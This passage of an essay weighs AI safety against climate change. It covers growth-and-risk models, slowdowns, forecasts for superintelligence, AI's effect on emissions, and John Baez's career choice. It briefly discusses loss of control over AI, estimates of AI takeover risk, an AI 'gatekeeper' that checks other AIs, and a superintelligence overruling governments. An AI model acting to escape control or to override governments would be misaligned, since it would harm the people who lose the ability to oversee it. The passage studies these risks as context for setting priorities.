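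Tomasik's reasoning applies best to disasters that leave several powerful states with working laboratories. If every laboratory closed, nobody could race, at least until recovery. A severe food crisis or a limited war is more likely to leave AI companies running under governments that trust each other less. That lowers *s* in the two-factor model even if *q* does not change. This is a better reason than the foreclosure argument to work on climate change or nuclear war for the sake of AI safety.

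### When faster growth lowers the total risk

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have worked out a more formal case for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with "state risk", the danger of living with technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Each level of technology carries some yearly risk of existential catastrophe. Then:

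total risk = the sum, over all levels, of yearly risk × years spent at that level

chance of survival = *e*^(−total risk)

Suppose that humanity must pass through three stages of fifty years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, before reaching a safe one. The yearly risks add up to 0.25, so the chance of survival is 78%. If progress is twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each stage, so the total falls to 0.125 and the chance of survival rises to 88%. If progress stops for good at the second stage, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

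The result requires technology to become safe eventually. If it never does, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it might become safe because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they will give up more income for protection. Risk can then rise and later fall, as pollution has done in some rich countries, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. This requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as incomes rise, and safety measures to be effective enough to outpace the new dangers. In their illustration, with a yearly risk of 0.1% today and a 65% chance of long-term survival, jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

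*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls Aschenbrenner's earlier version of this argument counter-intuitive, since a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year. The benefit is that there are fewer dangerous years.

The argument also assumes that safety speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time regardless of growth, while dangerous technology improves with growth. In that example, faster growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Yudkowsky had described nearly the same situation in 2013, with a theory that takes a fixed number of years to develop. The economists and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about the logic than about whether faster technological progress also speeds up safety.

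AI may also carry a different danger, which the paper calls "transition risk". It comes from each step in developing a new technology, as the danger in Russian roulette comes from each pull of the trigger. If speed doesn't affect how risky each step is, going faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping reduces it. If hurried steps are more dangerous, going faster can raise the total. Superintelligence seems closer to a transition risk than a state risk, because much of the danger lies in building the first one before anyone knows how to make it safe.

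Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter from 2PM, the safest rate is finite when haste makes experiments more dangerous, but it stays positive as long as existing technologies carry any risk.

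Critics have doubted that governments would respond as the model requires. Responding to the draft Aschenbrenner posted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Carl Shulman objected that rivalry drives much of the dangerous spending, however rich people are. A planner acting for the whole world would never have paid for nuclear arsenals, yet several governments did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. According to a forum summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad complained that the 2020 model treated consumption as the source of risk when technology was the more plausible cause. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, which addresses Thorstad's objection but not Shulman's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could overturn their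 conclusion.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, collapse is worse than slow growth. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to face the nuclear standoffs and new biological dangers again. If that century carried an average risk of one in a thousand per year, repeating it would reduce the chance of survival by nearly a tenth.

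### Why the argument does not justify causing a disaster

The people who suggested that a disaster might buy time did not want anyone to cause one, including the participant in the 2011 discussion of nuclear war. A commenter on *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a post that warned against stagnation, thought that a rebuilt civilisation might be more careful the second time, but objected to the scenario because it meant almost certain death. Yudkowsky added a note to his own post saying that deliberately slowing world growth would probably achieve very little and that many ways of trying were risky. Tomasik wrote that even if catastrophes turned out to be good for the far future, "we should never support them".

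They were right. The chance that a disaster would have a good side effect does not justify causing one. Doing so would mean killing or ruining people who had not agreed to it, for a benefit that nobody can show exists. In the toy race, the benefit disappears if safety work stops too, and the growth model and Tomasik's argument both suggest that the result could be worse than no delay. An attack in the name of AI safety would also destroy the trust that any agreement on AI depends on and give governments good reason to treat the whole field as a threat.

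### Negotiated slowdowns

In 2026, people are debating a slowdown in which companies or governments would agree to develop the most capable AI more slowly, or to stop for a time. The Future of Life Institute made an early proposal in a 2023 open letter, asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. MIRI seeks an international halt, which would go much further.

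Such an agreement would let universities and power stations keep running and safety researchers keep working. If only AI development stops for 15 years in the toy case, superintelligence arrives in year 35, five years after the theory is ready. The growth model does not contradict this, because it concerns technological progress as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back particular dangerous technologies may lower risk, and say their paper is not an argument against regulation.

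The concentration of chipmaking, which makes AI research vulnerable to a disaster, would also help governments enforce a halt. Kokotajlo noted that one country, or a few working together, could restrict AI research by controlling the hardware supply. But he also described a "hardware overhang", in which so many chips are available that AI advances very quickly once the software is ready. If chips keep improving during a halt, developers will make up some of the lost time afterwards. Suppose the halt in the toy case runs from year 10 to year 25, and better chips then double each worker's output. The remaining 300 worker-years take five years instead of ten, so the 15-year halt delays superintelligence by only ten years, and it arrives in year 30, the same year as the theory.

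The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* guessed that the most valuable period is between when researchers understand roughly how to build human-level AI and when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter also guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. A halt at that stage would let researchers study machines similar to the ones that worry them, which they could not do in 2013.

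Waiting is risky because other dangers continue. If they carry a yearly risk of one in a thousand and *s* starts at 50%, a ten-year halt is worthwhile if it raises *s* above about 50.5%. That is a small increase to require from ten years of research. The required increase would be much larger if enforcing the halt brought the great powers close to war. At a yearly risk of one in a hundred, *s* would have to reach about 55%.

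## Whether advanced AI could arrive in time to limit climate change

Other dangers, including climate change, continue while people wait for superintelligence. Some transhumanists hoped superintelligence would make up for the wait by solving these problems once it arrived. In June 2008 the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder argued that it would come too late.

### Schroeder's two deadlines

In *No time for the singularity*, written as advice to other science fiction writers, Schroeder (2008) granted, for the sake of argument, that computers would exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and then quickly make themselves godlike. But "25 years is too late", he wrote. Unless people solved the climate problem within a decade, he argued, some of the damage would be irreversible, and no machine could overcome the laws of thermodynamics, however intelligent it was. People would have to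 rely on existing tools, such as wind power. He told his colleagues to forget the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, because the decisive moment would come before it.

Boing Boing, a widely read blog, quoted a passage that presents the foreclosure argument as a story. An AI becomes conscious in the last research lab in the world and announces that it knows the answer, but rioters are already breaking in, and one of them unplugs it.

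The futurist Jamais Cascio replied that smaller gains in intelligence would help before superintelligence arrived. Michael Anissimov, a singularitarian blogger, replied that superintelligence would solve many problems at once. Schroeder conceded part of the argument in the comments, but his advice to cut emissions immediately holds up even if AI helps somewhat.

Later AI tools that are far from superintelligent support Cascio's point. Google's FloodHub uses machine learning to forecast floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, and IceNet predicts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based model.

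Schroeder's deadlines fall in about 2018 and 2033. The first passed with emissions higher than when he wrote, so by his reasoning it was already too late. But the outlook has improved since then, largely because of cheap wind and solar power. He was right about which tools to count on, but wrong to think that action would be useless after a certain date. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, which adds roughly 0.02°C. A decade of emissions at that rate adds about 0.2°C, which is serious, but the next decade's emissions matter just as much.

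He also worried that warming seas would release methane from frozen deposits under the seabed. The IPCC considered this very unlikely to cause detectable warming this century.

He was half right about thermodynamics. Cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The theoretical minimum energy for separating that much is about 28,000 terawatt-hours, nearly as much electricity as the world generates in a year, and real machines need well over ten times the minimum. Removal on that scale is therefore physically possible but would take an enormous amount of energy. Other losses would be harder to reverse. The IPCC expects coral reefs to decline by 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C, and a superintelligence that arrived afterwards could not simply restore the old reefs.

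The second deadline is still seven years away. Schroeder assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive by 2033, in order to show that it wouldn't matter. Several well-informed forecasters now expect it sooner.

### AI as a remedy for other risks

Anissimov's reply is an instance of the broader claim that a Friendly AI would remove all other risks. In 2010, multifoliaterose accepted a weaker version of this claim as a reason to favour AI work, all else being equal. The claim is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A good enough plan and a rocket would probably stop an asteroid. A machine might design a vaccine for a new disease in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of doses.

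Nuclear war is much harder for an AI to prevent. Governments already know how to dismantle warheads, so the problem isn't waiting on a discovery that an AI could make. A Friendly AI could remove this danger only by persuading the nuclear powers to disarm or by overruling them. An AI that overruled them would resemble the benevolent world government that Carl Shulman discussed with Nesov, with a machine in charge. The claim that Friendly AI would remove all other risks therefore assumes that the AI has a great deal of power as well as good goals.

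The other objection is that advanced AI can limit climate change only if civilisation lasts long enough to build it. This matters more the longer AI takes to build. If the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends research is 0.1% a year, the chance of one within *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.5% over five years and 4.9% over fifty.

| Yearly risk | 50-year wait | 12-year wait | 5-year wait | 1-year wait |
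|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 39% | 11% | 4.9% | 1% |

Suppose again that AI has a 50% chance of turning out safe. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, removing all the risk would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2.4 percentage points if superintelligence is fifty years away, but by only 0.25 points if it is five years away. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about climate change and nuclear weapons and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much the foreclosure argument is worth, because one expects superintelligence much sooner than the other.

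### Yudkowsky's reluctance and "Timescales Matter"

When Baez asked him about timescales in the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make up an answer. He thought it was much easier to say whether an intelligence explosion would happen than when. One LessWrong member recalled that Yudkowsky split his planning about equally between futures where superintelligence came before 2040 and futures where it came later.

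Someone replied that the more widely a person spreads the probability of superintelligence over time, the less of it falls in the near future, and the safer that person should feel. This is true in general, but a 50% chance before 2040 still leaves a lot of probability in the near future. If the yearly chance were constant from 2011, there would be about a 41% chance of superintelligence by 2033, Schroeder's date.

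Paul Christiano addressed this question in *Timescales Matter*, a LessWrong response to the interview. Yudkowsky had said that timescales should not dominate the decision. Christiano agreed for the choice between environmental work and work on AI, but he thought timescales were among the most important questions for his own choice of career, and he found his uncertainty about them "almost physically painful". He thought long-term activism and outreach were probably pointless if human-level AI was likely within a couple of decades, because their benefits would come too late, and that working on AI was probably pointless if human-level AI was unlikely this century. He considered both scenarios unlikely, and between them the right choice depended on an estimate that nobody could make well. He did not trust the dates given by either the Singularity Institute or the mainstream.

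One commenter told him to stop trying to improve his guess, because the commenter thought people's estimates differed because they had used different bad inputs. Another compared the problem to a strategy game in which a good player builds up production first and switches to the winning project only when the finish is close. That commenter roughly estimated that a median of 2030 was annoyingly close to the switching point, though the commenter's own median was nearer 2050. A third noted that a later AI would start on much better hardware and so might improve faster, which makes a long wait less reassuring.

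Christiano's reasoning also applies to climate work, though he didn't apply it there. A new wind farm avoids emissions for 25 years or more. If a safe superintelligence arrives in year five and makes clean power almost free, most of those emissions cuts would have happened without the wind farm. If the superintelligence arrives in year fifty, the wind farm was needed for its whole life. If people lose control of the superintelligence, the reasons for building the wind farm no longer matter.

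### Forecasts in late 2026

In *Timescales Matter*, Christiano was "rather skeptical" that human-level AI would come within a couple of decades. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover during that year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

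Much of the recent change in forecasts comes from one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (this is Brendan Halstead, not the John Halstead who studied climate change). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

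They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave the middle or end of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave the middle of 2028. Their main model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

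| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ord, earlier in 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
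| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought these updates went in the right direction but some people were overreacting. He also complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many of the updates were late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development. He wanted plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and would not fail if it didn't.

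Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He questions whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and real data stays fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

The early dates deserve some caution. The forecasters are mostly reacting to the same report about one company, so their agreement means less than if each had separate evidence. They also change their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and it could move back just as quickly. But even Erdil, the sceptic in the table, expects full automation around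 2040, which multifoliaterose would have called an early date in 2010.

When a forecast for advanced AI spans a wide range of dates, most of the foreclosure risk can come from the later ones. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a five-year wait and a 50% chance to a fifty-year wait. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the average risk of a research-ending catastrophe is 2.7%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the fifty-year wait. The foreclosure argument now depends mostly on forecasters being wrong or governments imposing a long delay, both of which are plausible.

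When the dispute began, climate change was considered the near-term risk and AI the long-term one. Loss of control over AI has since become a near-term risk, because companies could use AI to automate AI research and end up with systems they can't restrain. Christiano said that this used to be a hypothetical future risk and was now a severe one, even over the next six to twelve months. If his 10% estimate is ten times too high, the real figure of 1% is still ten times the illustrative 0.1% yearly risk of a research-ending catastrophe. Other parts of AI risk remain long-term, such as how people would divide the resources of space, which Shulman and Nesov argued about in 2010. The worst effects of warming are also still decades away.

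Some climate researchers have begun to consider how advanced AI could affect their work. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint, warns that AI risks may arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. It sets out three scenarios for AI and asks how climate researchers might change their public communication, train graduate students and work with AI safety researchers. It recommends no single response, which is reasonable given how much forecasts differ. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, when machines may be doing much of the analysis the student trained for. Research on cooling centres or flood defences could save lives before then, while refining estimates of sea level in 2200 can more easily wait.

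### Emissions saved and emissions added

Existing kinds of AI already both raise and lower emissions. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with a future in which governments keep their announced climate pledges. That cut equals about 5–9% of the world's emissions in 2025. They also estimated that the electricity used by data centres for all purposes would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

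| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get more usable electricity from solar and wind by forecasting supply and demand | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Find better-tasting and perhaps cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase sharing, improve batteries and place chargers well | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues rated each clean product for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-colour scale, which allows 125 combinations. They matched each combination to a market share, using the S-shaped curve that earlier technologies followed as they spread. Then they judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035, so AI's contribution is largely an assumption of the model. For instance, they assumed AI would make meat substitutes taste better and, in the most ambitious case, also make them as cheap as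 meat. That raises the substitutes' market share from 8–14% to 27–50%.

It is hard to believe that half of the world's meat and dairy could be replaced in nine years. Without that sector, the saving falls to about 2.3 billion tonnes, which is still more than data centres would add. The power estimate assumes that AI raises the output of solar and wind by up to 20%. If the gain were half that, the saving would fall further, to about 1.4 billion tonnes, which is within the range for added emissions. The study also leaves out AI's use in high-emission industries and rebound effects, such as people consuming more because AI has made things cheaper. But it covers only three sectors, so it may miss savings elsewhere. AI can probably save more than it emits, but the margin is much less secure than it appears from the headline figures.

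The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a smaller burden from data centres. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) projects that their electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, the fastest-growing kind, rose by 50% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose by 3% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep moving to tasks such as generating video or running agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

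The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, equal to 3% of the world's final energy consumption. But it estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, an effect that Stern and colleagues did not count. The two effects could roughly cancel out. The agency thinks energy policy and energy technology will matter far more than either. In an earlier report, it called AI a useful tool for cutting emissions but "not a silver bullet".

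Some technology leaders accept AI's extra emissions as a bet. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than hold AI back. Even an extra 1.6 billion tonnes a year for ten years would add less than 0.01°C of warming. The larger risk is losing control of the AI that is supposed to help, and Schmidt's bet increases that risk by favouring speed.

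### From a solution to a lower temperature

Even if an advanced AI found a perfect plan for limiting climate change, people would still have to carry it out. Discovery matters because the IEA has estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 must come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AI is already good at discovery. Google DeepMind's GNoME identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells. Engineers then have to make the materials, test them, build factories and replace what is already in use. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, and manufacturers sell about 90 million a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about seventeen years, even if every new vehicle were electric from tomorrow.

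The AI industry has run into this problem itself. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, yet their data centres wait for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines. Robots may eventually speed up construction, but AI could automate white-collar work well before then. Erdil's predictions for 2027 included AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

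In a rough calculation of how much the building time matters, carbon dioxide emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year until a safe superintelligence arrives, then fall in a straight line to zero. Warming starts at 1.4°C.

| Superintelligence arrives | Time to reach zero emissions | Final warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 20 years | 1.7°C |
| 2033 | 50 years | 2.0°C |
| 2060 | 20 years | 2.2°C |
| 2060 | 50 years | 2.5°C |

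Contrary to Schroeder, advanced AI arriving in 2033 would not be too late to limit climate change, though it would not undo the warming that had already happened. Taking fifty years to build everything instead of twenty would do as much harm as a fifteen-year delay in the AI's arrival. Emissions cuts made before then lower the result in every row of the table. They also help if advanced AI never arrives or isn't safe, a case the table leaves out.

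Reaching political agreement on climate policy may take longer than building low-carbon infrastructure. Economists have recommended a price on carbon for about half a century, yet Australia introduced one in 2012 and repealed it two years later. A lack of economic expertise was not the obstacle. AI could help a little, by showing which policies have worked or by reassuring investors about projects in poor countries, but coal companies would still lose money from a carbon price and lobby against it.

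Solar geoengineering, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is the hardest case. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree, shows that it would work. It would also be cheap enough for one large country to do alone, but it could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. If governments kept spraying for decades while emissions continued, and then suddenly stopped spraying because of a war, for instance, the warming it had masked would return within years. A superintelligence could predict the side effects much better than people can, and perhaps design fair compensation for the losers. But a government that expected drought could still refuse the plan, and the superintelligence would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to change its mind or powerful enough to ignore the refusal. People could safely give a machine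 that kind of power only if they had already worked out how to make it Friendly.

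## Where one more researcher or dollar does most good

Both Friendly AI and climate change need work, so a person choosing a career or deciding where to donate needs to know which problem is bigger and how much one more worker or dollar would add to what others are already doing. Economists call this added benefit marginal value. John Baez was trying to make this kind of decision when he interviewed Yudkowsky.

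### Baez's question and Yudkowsky's answer

Baez is a mathematical physicist and an expert in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. In *Science and the Environment* (2008), he wondered whether someone like him could do anything for the planet that a biologist or politician couldn't do better. In the summer of 2010 he gave up his old research and started a blog, *Azimuth*. He also gathered volunteers, many of them programmers, to compile scientific information about environmental problems. He interviewed Yudkowsky that autumn, partly to help decide what to do next.

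In the last part of the interview, *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, Baez (2011) told Yudkowsky that a mass extinction was under way, that its effects would be painfully obvious by the end of the century, and that even small efforts might decide which species survived. He could imagine technological optimists promising to remove carbon dioxide from the air with nanotechnology and revive lost species from their DNA, but he worried that the technology would come too late. He wasn't attacking Yudkowsky's priorities, and pointed out that the world's billions of people don't all have to do the same thing.

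Yudkowsky began by warning that intuition is a poor guide to scale. Researchers had asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People picture one struggling bird and ignore the number, so Yudkowsky thought that anyone choosing between good causes had to deliberately consider how much is at stake, which he called scope, and how much difference one more contribution would make.

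On scope, he asked Baez to compare two histories of the universe. Intelligent life flourishes in both, but humanity saves 95% of today's non-primate species in one and only 80% in the other. He thought this difference mattered little compared with whether intelligent life flourishes at all, so even a large chance of saving the extra species could hardly make up for a tiny increase in the chance of human extinction. For instance, if survival is worth 1,000 times as much as the extra species, a 50% chance of saving them is worth as much as a 0.05-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. Whether very small probabilities should decide such questions is a separate dispute.

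He said that millions of people already worked on environmentalism and practically nobody worked on some of the major existential risks. If ten people had been working on environmentalism and millions on Friendly AI, he would have considered giving the next dollar to environmentalism.

Yudkowsky's last consideration was comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work they are best at relative to the alternatives. His example was a lawyer who volunteers for an hour in a soup kitchen. If the lawyer earns $300 an hour and kitchen staff cost $20, another hour of legal work would pay for fifteen hours of help. He admitted that most people could not work effectively on AI, but said they could work on another existential risk, help people reason better, or earn money and donate it. He didn't know exactly what Baez should do, but was confident enough to say "not environmentalism".

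Baez replied "Ably argued!" and ended the interview. Yudkowsky had put the midpoint of his planning at around 2030, though a LessWrong member later remembered the date as 2040.

### Climate damage as a cause of existential risk

Yudkowsky's comparison is a fair answer to Baez's question about species, but climate change affects people too. In a LessWrong discussion, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, the member who posted the interview praised Yudkowsky's reasoning but said it left out that anything that changes human society has some effect on the chance of extinction. The member's examples were global warming and even the American intervention in Libya that year, though the member had no idea whether the intervention raised or lowered the risk. On this view, the comparison is between a direct and an indirect way of protecting humanity's future.

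Yudkowsky accepted that an environmental catastrophe could bring down civilisation, but thought that another civilisation would rise "a century or two later". To count the collapse as an existential loss, one would have to show that the present civilisation had a better than average chance of creating a good future. Rodriguez's later estimate of 100 to 3,700 years suggests that Yudkowsky was too optimistic about the timing.

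He also said that work on a short-term problem would affect existential risk only indirectly, so its value had to be discounted, probably by a lot. A LessWrong commenter discussing *What To Do* (2011), Baez's later blog post about his choice, gave a reason for a large discount. The commenter thought people could work around most problems, for example by using nuclear power when fossil fuels ran out or genetically modified crops when harvests suffered, but could not work around a runaway AI.

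The discount is hard to estimate, but it can't be assumed to settle the matter. Suppose, as in the earlier example of strained politics, that warming lowers the chance of safe AI from 50% to 49%. A donation that prevented one ten-thousandth of the warming, and so one ten-thousandth of that harm, would raise the chance of safe AI by 0.0001 percentage points. If the same money would raise the chance by more when spent directly on AI safety, the donor should still prefer AI safety. The objection therefore shows that climate work has some value for survival, though Yudkowsky's species comparison gives it none, but whether climate work is the better choice depends on how much each further dollar achieves.

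### What Baez did instead

Some LessWrong members assumed that Baez had conceded the argument and then ignored it. He joined the discussion to correct them, writing that the interview had helped him decide not to do "environmentalism" in the usual sense. He said it only made sense for him to do something new, and that this should involve mathematics because he had spent forty years getting good at it.

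In *What To Do*, Baez replied to a reader who asked about Yudkowsky's claim that millions of people were already working on the environment. He wrote that he would happily leave environmental problems to others, but this seemed less and less defensible because so many people were already doing the same. He thought his Azimuth Project was unconventional enough to be worth trying, though it might "fall flat on its face". Its most visible part was a theory of networks, which he hoped would lead to the mathematics needed to understand complex systems. He was not satisfied with this answer, because he found it easy to have fun but very tricky to work out how best to help the world.

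One LessWrong poster decided that Baez and others like him were rationalising. Another member gave the more sensible reply that people can honestly disagree about probabilities. (The science fiction writer Greg Egan, who joined the argument on Baez's blog, was much ruder about Friendly AI than Baez ever was.)

Baez explained his disagreement more directly in March 2012, in a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2012), an organisation that evaluates charities. He expected AI safety to be important eventually, but he considered climate change and resource shortages more pressing and saw no sign that human-level AI was near. He was not persuaded by the argument that AI risk deserved more money because it received so little and the consequences could be so large. He also expected a serious oil shortage by about 2030, a forecast that so far looks wrong.

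He then named three parts of climate work that he thought people neglected because environmentalists found them impure: storing carbon dioxide underground, nuclear power and geoengineering. Without enough experiments on geoengineering, a desperate government might use it without knowing whether it was safe. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about the millions, because a crowded field can still have neglected areas, and a new worker can join a project in one of them. Some of these areas have since received funding. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of risky research, put about £57 million into a programme on cooling the climate.

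Baez's own plan didn't work out as he had hoped. In *Azimuth Project News*, Baez (2023) recalled that his group had built simple climate models for teaching and reproduced an attempt by others to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. He soon realised that he was much better at persuading other academics to work on things than at climate science or leading volunteers on a practical project. He helped speed up applied category theory, which uses mathematics to build large models out of smaller ones, and then worked on software for modelling epidemics. To use these methods on climate or energy, he would need an energetic expert willing to learn some category theory.

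Wolchover (2026) reported in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that applied category theorists had made no headway in climate science. Climate models already work well enough, and rebuilding them on firmer mathematical foundations would take a lot of effort before it brought any benefit. Category theory has done better in AI safety and in epidemiology, although few epidemiologists use the software yet.

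Britain's ARIA is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI programme, according to Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*. Its researchers want to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks other AIs and offers the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The programme funds at least nine projects in category theory. One belongs to the Topos Institute, which a former student of Baez runs, and three of the institute's researchers moved to Britain to work on it. Baez avoids working on AI himself because he dislikes fashionable subjects and thinks that AI mainly makes rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regretted forgetting to mention that AI wastes energy and that companies hope to use it to lay off staff. He is still glad that Britain funds AI safety research, though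 he is generally pessimistic about its chances against the race to develop AI quickly.

Yudkowsky was right that climate science would get little out of Baez, but partly for the wrong reason. He pointed to how many people already worked on climate, but the problem was that climate modellers had no pressing need for this kind of mathematics. Baez may have done more for AI safety by encouraging a new field than he would have by joining the Singularity Institute, whose main line of research later largely failed. Nobody planned this, and one career can't show which choices are best on average, but it does suggest that comparative advantage is hard to judge before someone has tried the work.

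### Money and people in the two fields

Yudkowsky's "millions" was a rough guess, and it depends on who counts as working on the environment. The International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Labour Organization counted 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy in 2023. Most people in those jobs make, install or maintain equipment, and few work on preventing a collapse of civilisation. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as AI governance. In 2022 he had estimated about 400 in all.

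Estimates of funding depend even more on what is counted. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimated that the world's climate finance totaled $1.9 trillion in 2023. That includes public and private investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming, including households' purchases of electric cars. ClimateWorks, a foundation, estimated that donors gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to reduce emissions that year, less than 2% of all philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was probably the largest donor to AI safety in 2023, and McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on the subject.

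| What the figure includes | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Climate finance, public and private | 2023 | $1.9 trillion |
| Donations for cutting emissions | 2023 | $9.3–15.8 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | 2023 | About $46 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, over several years | 2025 | £59 million |
| Jobs in renewable energy | 2023 | 16.2 million |
| Full-time workers in AI safety | 2025 | About 1,100 |

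Comparing donations with donations, climate donors gave between 200 and 340 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. The true ratio is lower, because other donors also fund AI safety, and AI companies pay for a lot of safety work without publishing what it costs. Dividing $1.9 trillion by $46 million to conclude that climate change gets 40,000 times as much attention would be misleading, because the larger figure includes commercial investment. Someone who buys a solar farm expects to make money from it, and the purchase doesn't leave less for a donor to do. Similarly, nobody counts the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI data centres as safety spending.

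These figures may soon be out of date. In October 2025, the foundation that controls OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and "AI resilience", but didn't say how it would divide the money. If a tenth of it went to AI safety over five years, that would be $500 million a year, more than ten times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. For comparison, the Singularity Institute reported about $432,000 in gifts on its tax filing for 2009.

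Much of the difference arises because, as Shulman observed in 2010, people work on most existential risks for ordinary reasons. Warming has one visible cause and is already happening, so it fits the familiar idea of pollution. People oppose nuclear weapons mainly because of the deaths they expect from a war, and much less because its aftermath might kill everyone. Ordinary motives can also fade. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the main private funders of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Donors now give the field only tens of millions of dollars a year, which makes nuclear security about as neglected as AI safety.

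### How diminishing returns can reverse a ranking

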